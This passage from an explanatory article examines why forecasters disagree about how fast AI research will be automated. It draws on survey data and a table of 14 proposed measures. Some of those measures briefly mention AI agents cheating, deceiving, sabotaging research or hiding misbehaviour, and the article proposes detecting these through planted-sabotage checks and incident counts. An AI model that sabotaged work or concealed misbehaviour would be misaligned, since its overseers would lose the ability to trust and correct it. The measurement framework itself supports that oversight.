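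These theories let people explain away evidence against their forecasts. When the workshop took place, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed them. Conversely, if a believer in rapid progress pointed to the growing share of tasks that AI does, a sceptic could reply that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so quick progress on them only brings the next obstacle closer. The two sides disagree about whether success on checkable work predicts success on the rest.

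The available data don't rule out any of the four theories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports no direct evidence on how far slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, would limit progress. There are also no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The 2024 pessimists could therefore expect agents to improve but research to change little, and people can still disagree widely about how well extra labour makes up for scarce compute.

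LEAP partly tests whether shared evidence brings forecasters closer to agreement. In waves 1 and 8, panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, which suggests that shared evidence does bring them closer. But after the same nine months of news, 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

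A person's theory of progress is a useful explanation for their forecast only if it also predicts their other answers, and isn't just a label for whatever other causes can't explain. METR's small pilot survey hints that it does. The superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration much more likely when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, but the experts' estimates hardly changed under the same assumption. The two groups evidently connected capable agents to faster progress in different ways.

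### Measurements that could separate the causes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and what follows from it. Most of them would also help explain why forecasters disagree, though they weren't designed for that. The right-hand column below gives the cause of disagreement that each measure could best test.

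| Measure | What it records | Cause it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of AI research skills | Scores on tasks from coding to picking ideas | Checkability |
| 2. Controlled comparisons | How people, agents and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Daily use |
| 3. Planted sabotage | Share of deliberate sabotage that a company's checks catch | Checkability |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | How readily agents cheat or deceive | Checkability |
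| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Theories of progress |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much people use AI and how much they think it helps | Daily use |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research directions and training runs | Theories of progress |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Theories of progress |
| 9. Later review of agents' work | Share with defects, by how closely people had checked it | Checkability |
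| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Checkability |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Commercial interest |
| 12. Use of compute | How much goes to agents, experiments and training | Theories of progress |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Commercial interest |
| 14. Permissions | What agents may do without human approval | Commercial interest |

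Several of the measures are more informative in pairs. If staff report that AI makes them four times as fast but a controlled comparison shows a speedup of only 1.6 times, daily use is inflating their estimates. If the two agree, sceptics have less reason to dismiss what employees say. A rising score on research tests is more informative if later reviews also find fewer defects in work that nobody had checked closely. Those reviews would also replace the invented error rates in the delegation formula with measured ones.

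The measures for commercial interest compare what a company says with what it does. If a company tells investors that its agents can replace researchers but doesn't let the agents do anything important without approval, outsiders have a reason to discount its forecasts. Headcount is harder to interpret. A company might keep hiring because it doesn't believe its own predictions, or because agents keep creating new work for people, as in the expanding pie.

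Researchers' time and compute efficiency together could help to distinguish the four theories from the workshop, because each implies a different combination.

| Theory | Researchers' work | Gains in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Fewer and fewer tasks are left for people | Speed up |
| Fizzle | Fewer and fewer tasks are left for people | Slow down |
| Amdahl's law | The same few tasks take up most of the time | Limited by those tasks |
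| Expanding pie | New kinds of task keep appearing | Can stay fast |

An explosion and an Amdahl's law world would look alike at first, because both begin with agents taking over the easier tasks. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting strategy. They warn that there may be little evidence about the last step until shortly before full automation.

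Testing whether private knowledge explains the different dates requires another method, because most of these numbers exist only inside companies. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Researchers could ask a group of outside experts for their dates, show them the confidential data and ask again. If their dates moved close to those of company staff, private knowledge had caused the gap. None of the 14 measures would show the effect of selection. Measuring that requires a survey that follows up with the people who declined to answer.

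Headcount, use of compute and capital share should be the easiest measures to start with, since companies already hold most of the data. Later reviews of agents' work would take the most effort, because a company would have to label what agents produced, record how closely people had checked it and trace defects back to it months later. Whichever measures companies adopt, forecasters would need to write down in advance what results would change their dates. Otherwise, both sides could explain the results away, as they did with the mouse and keyboard.
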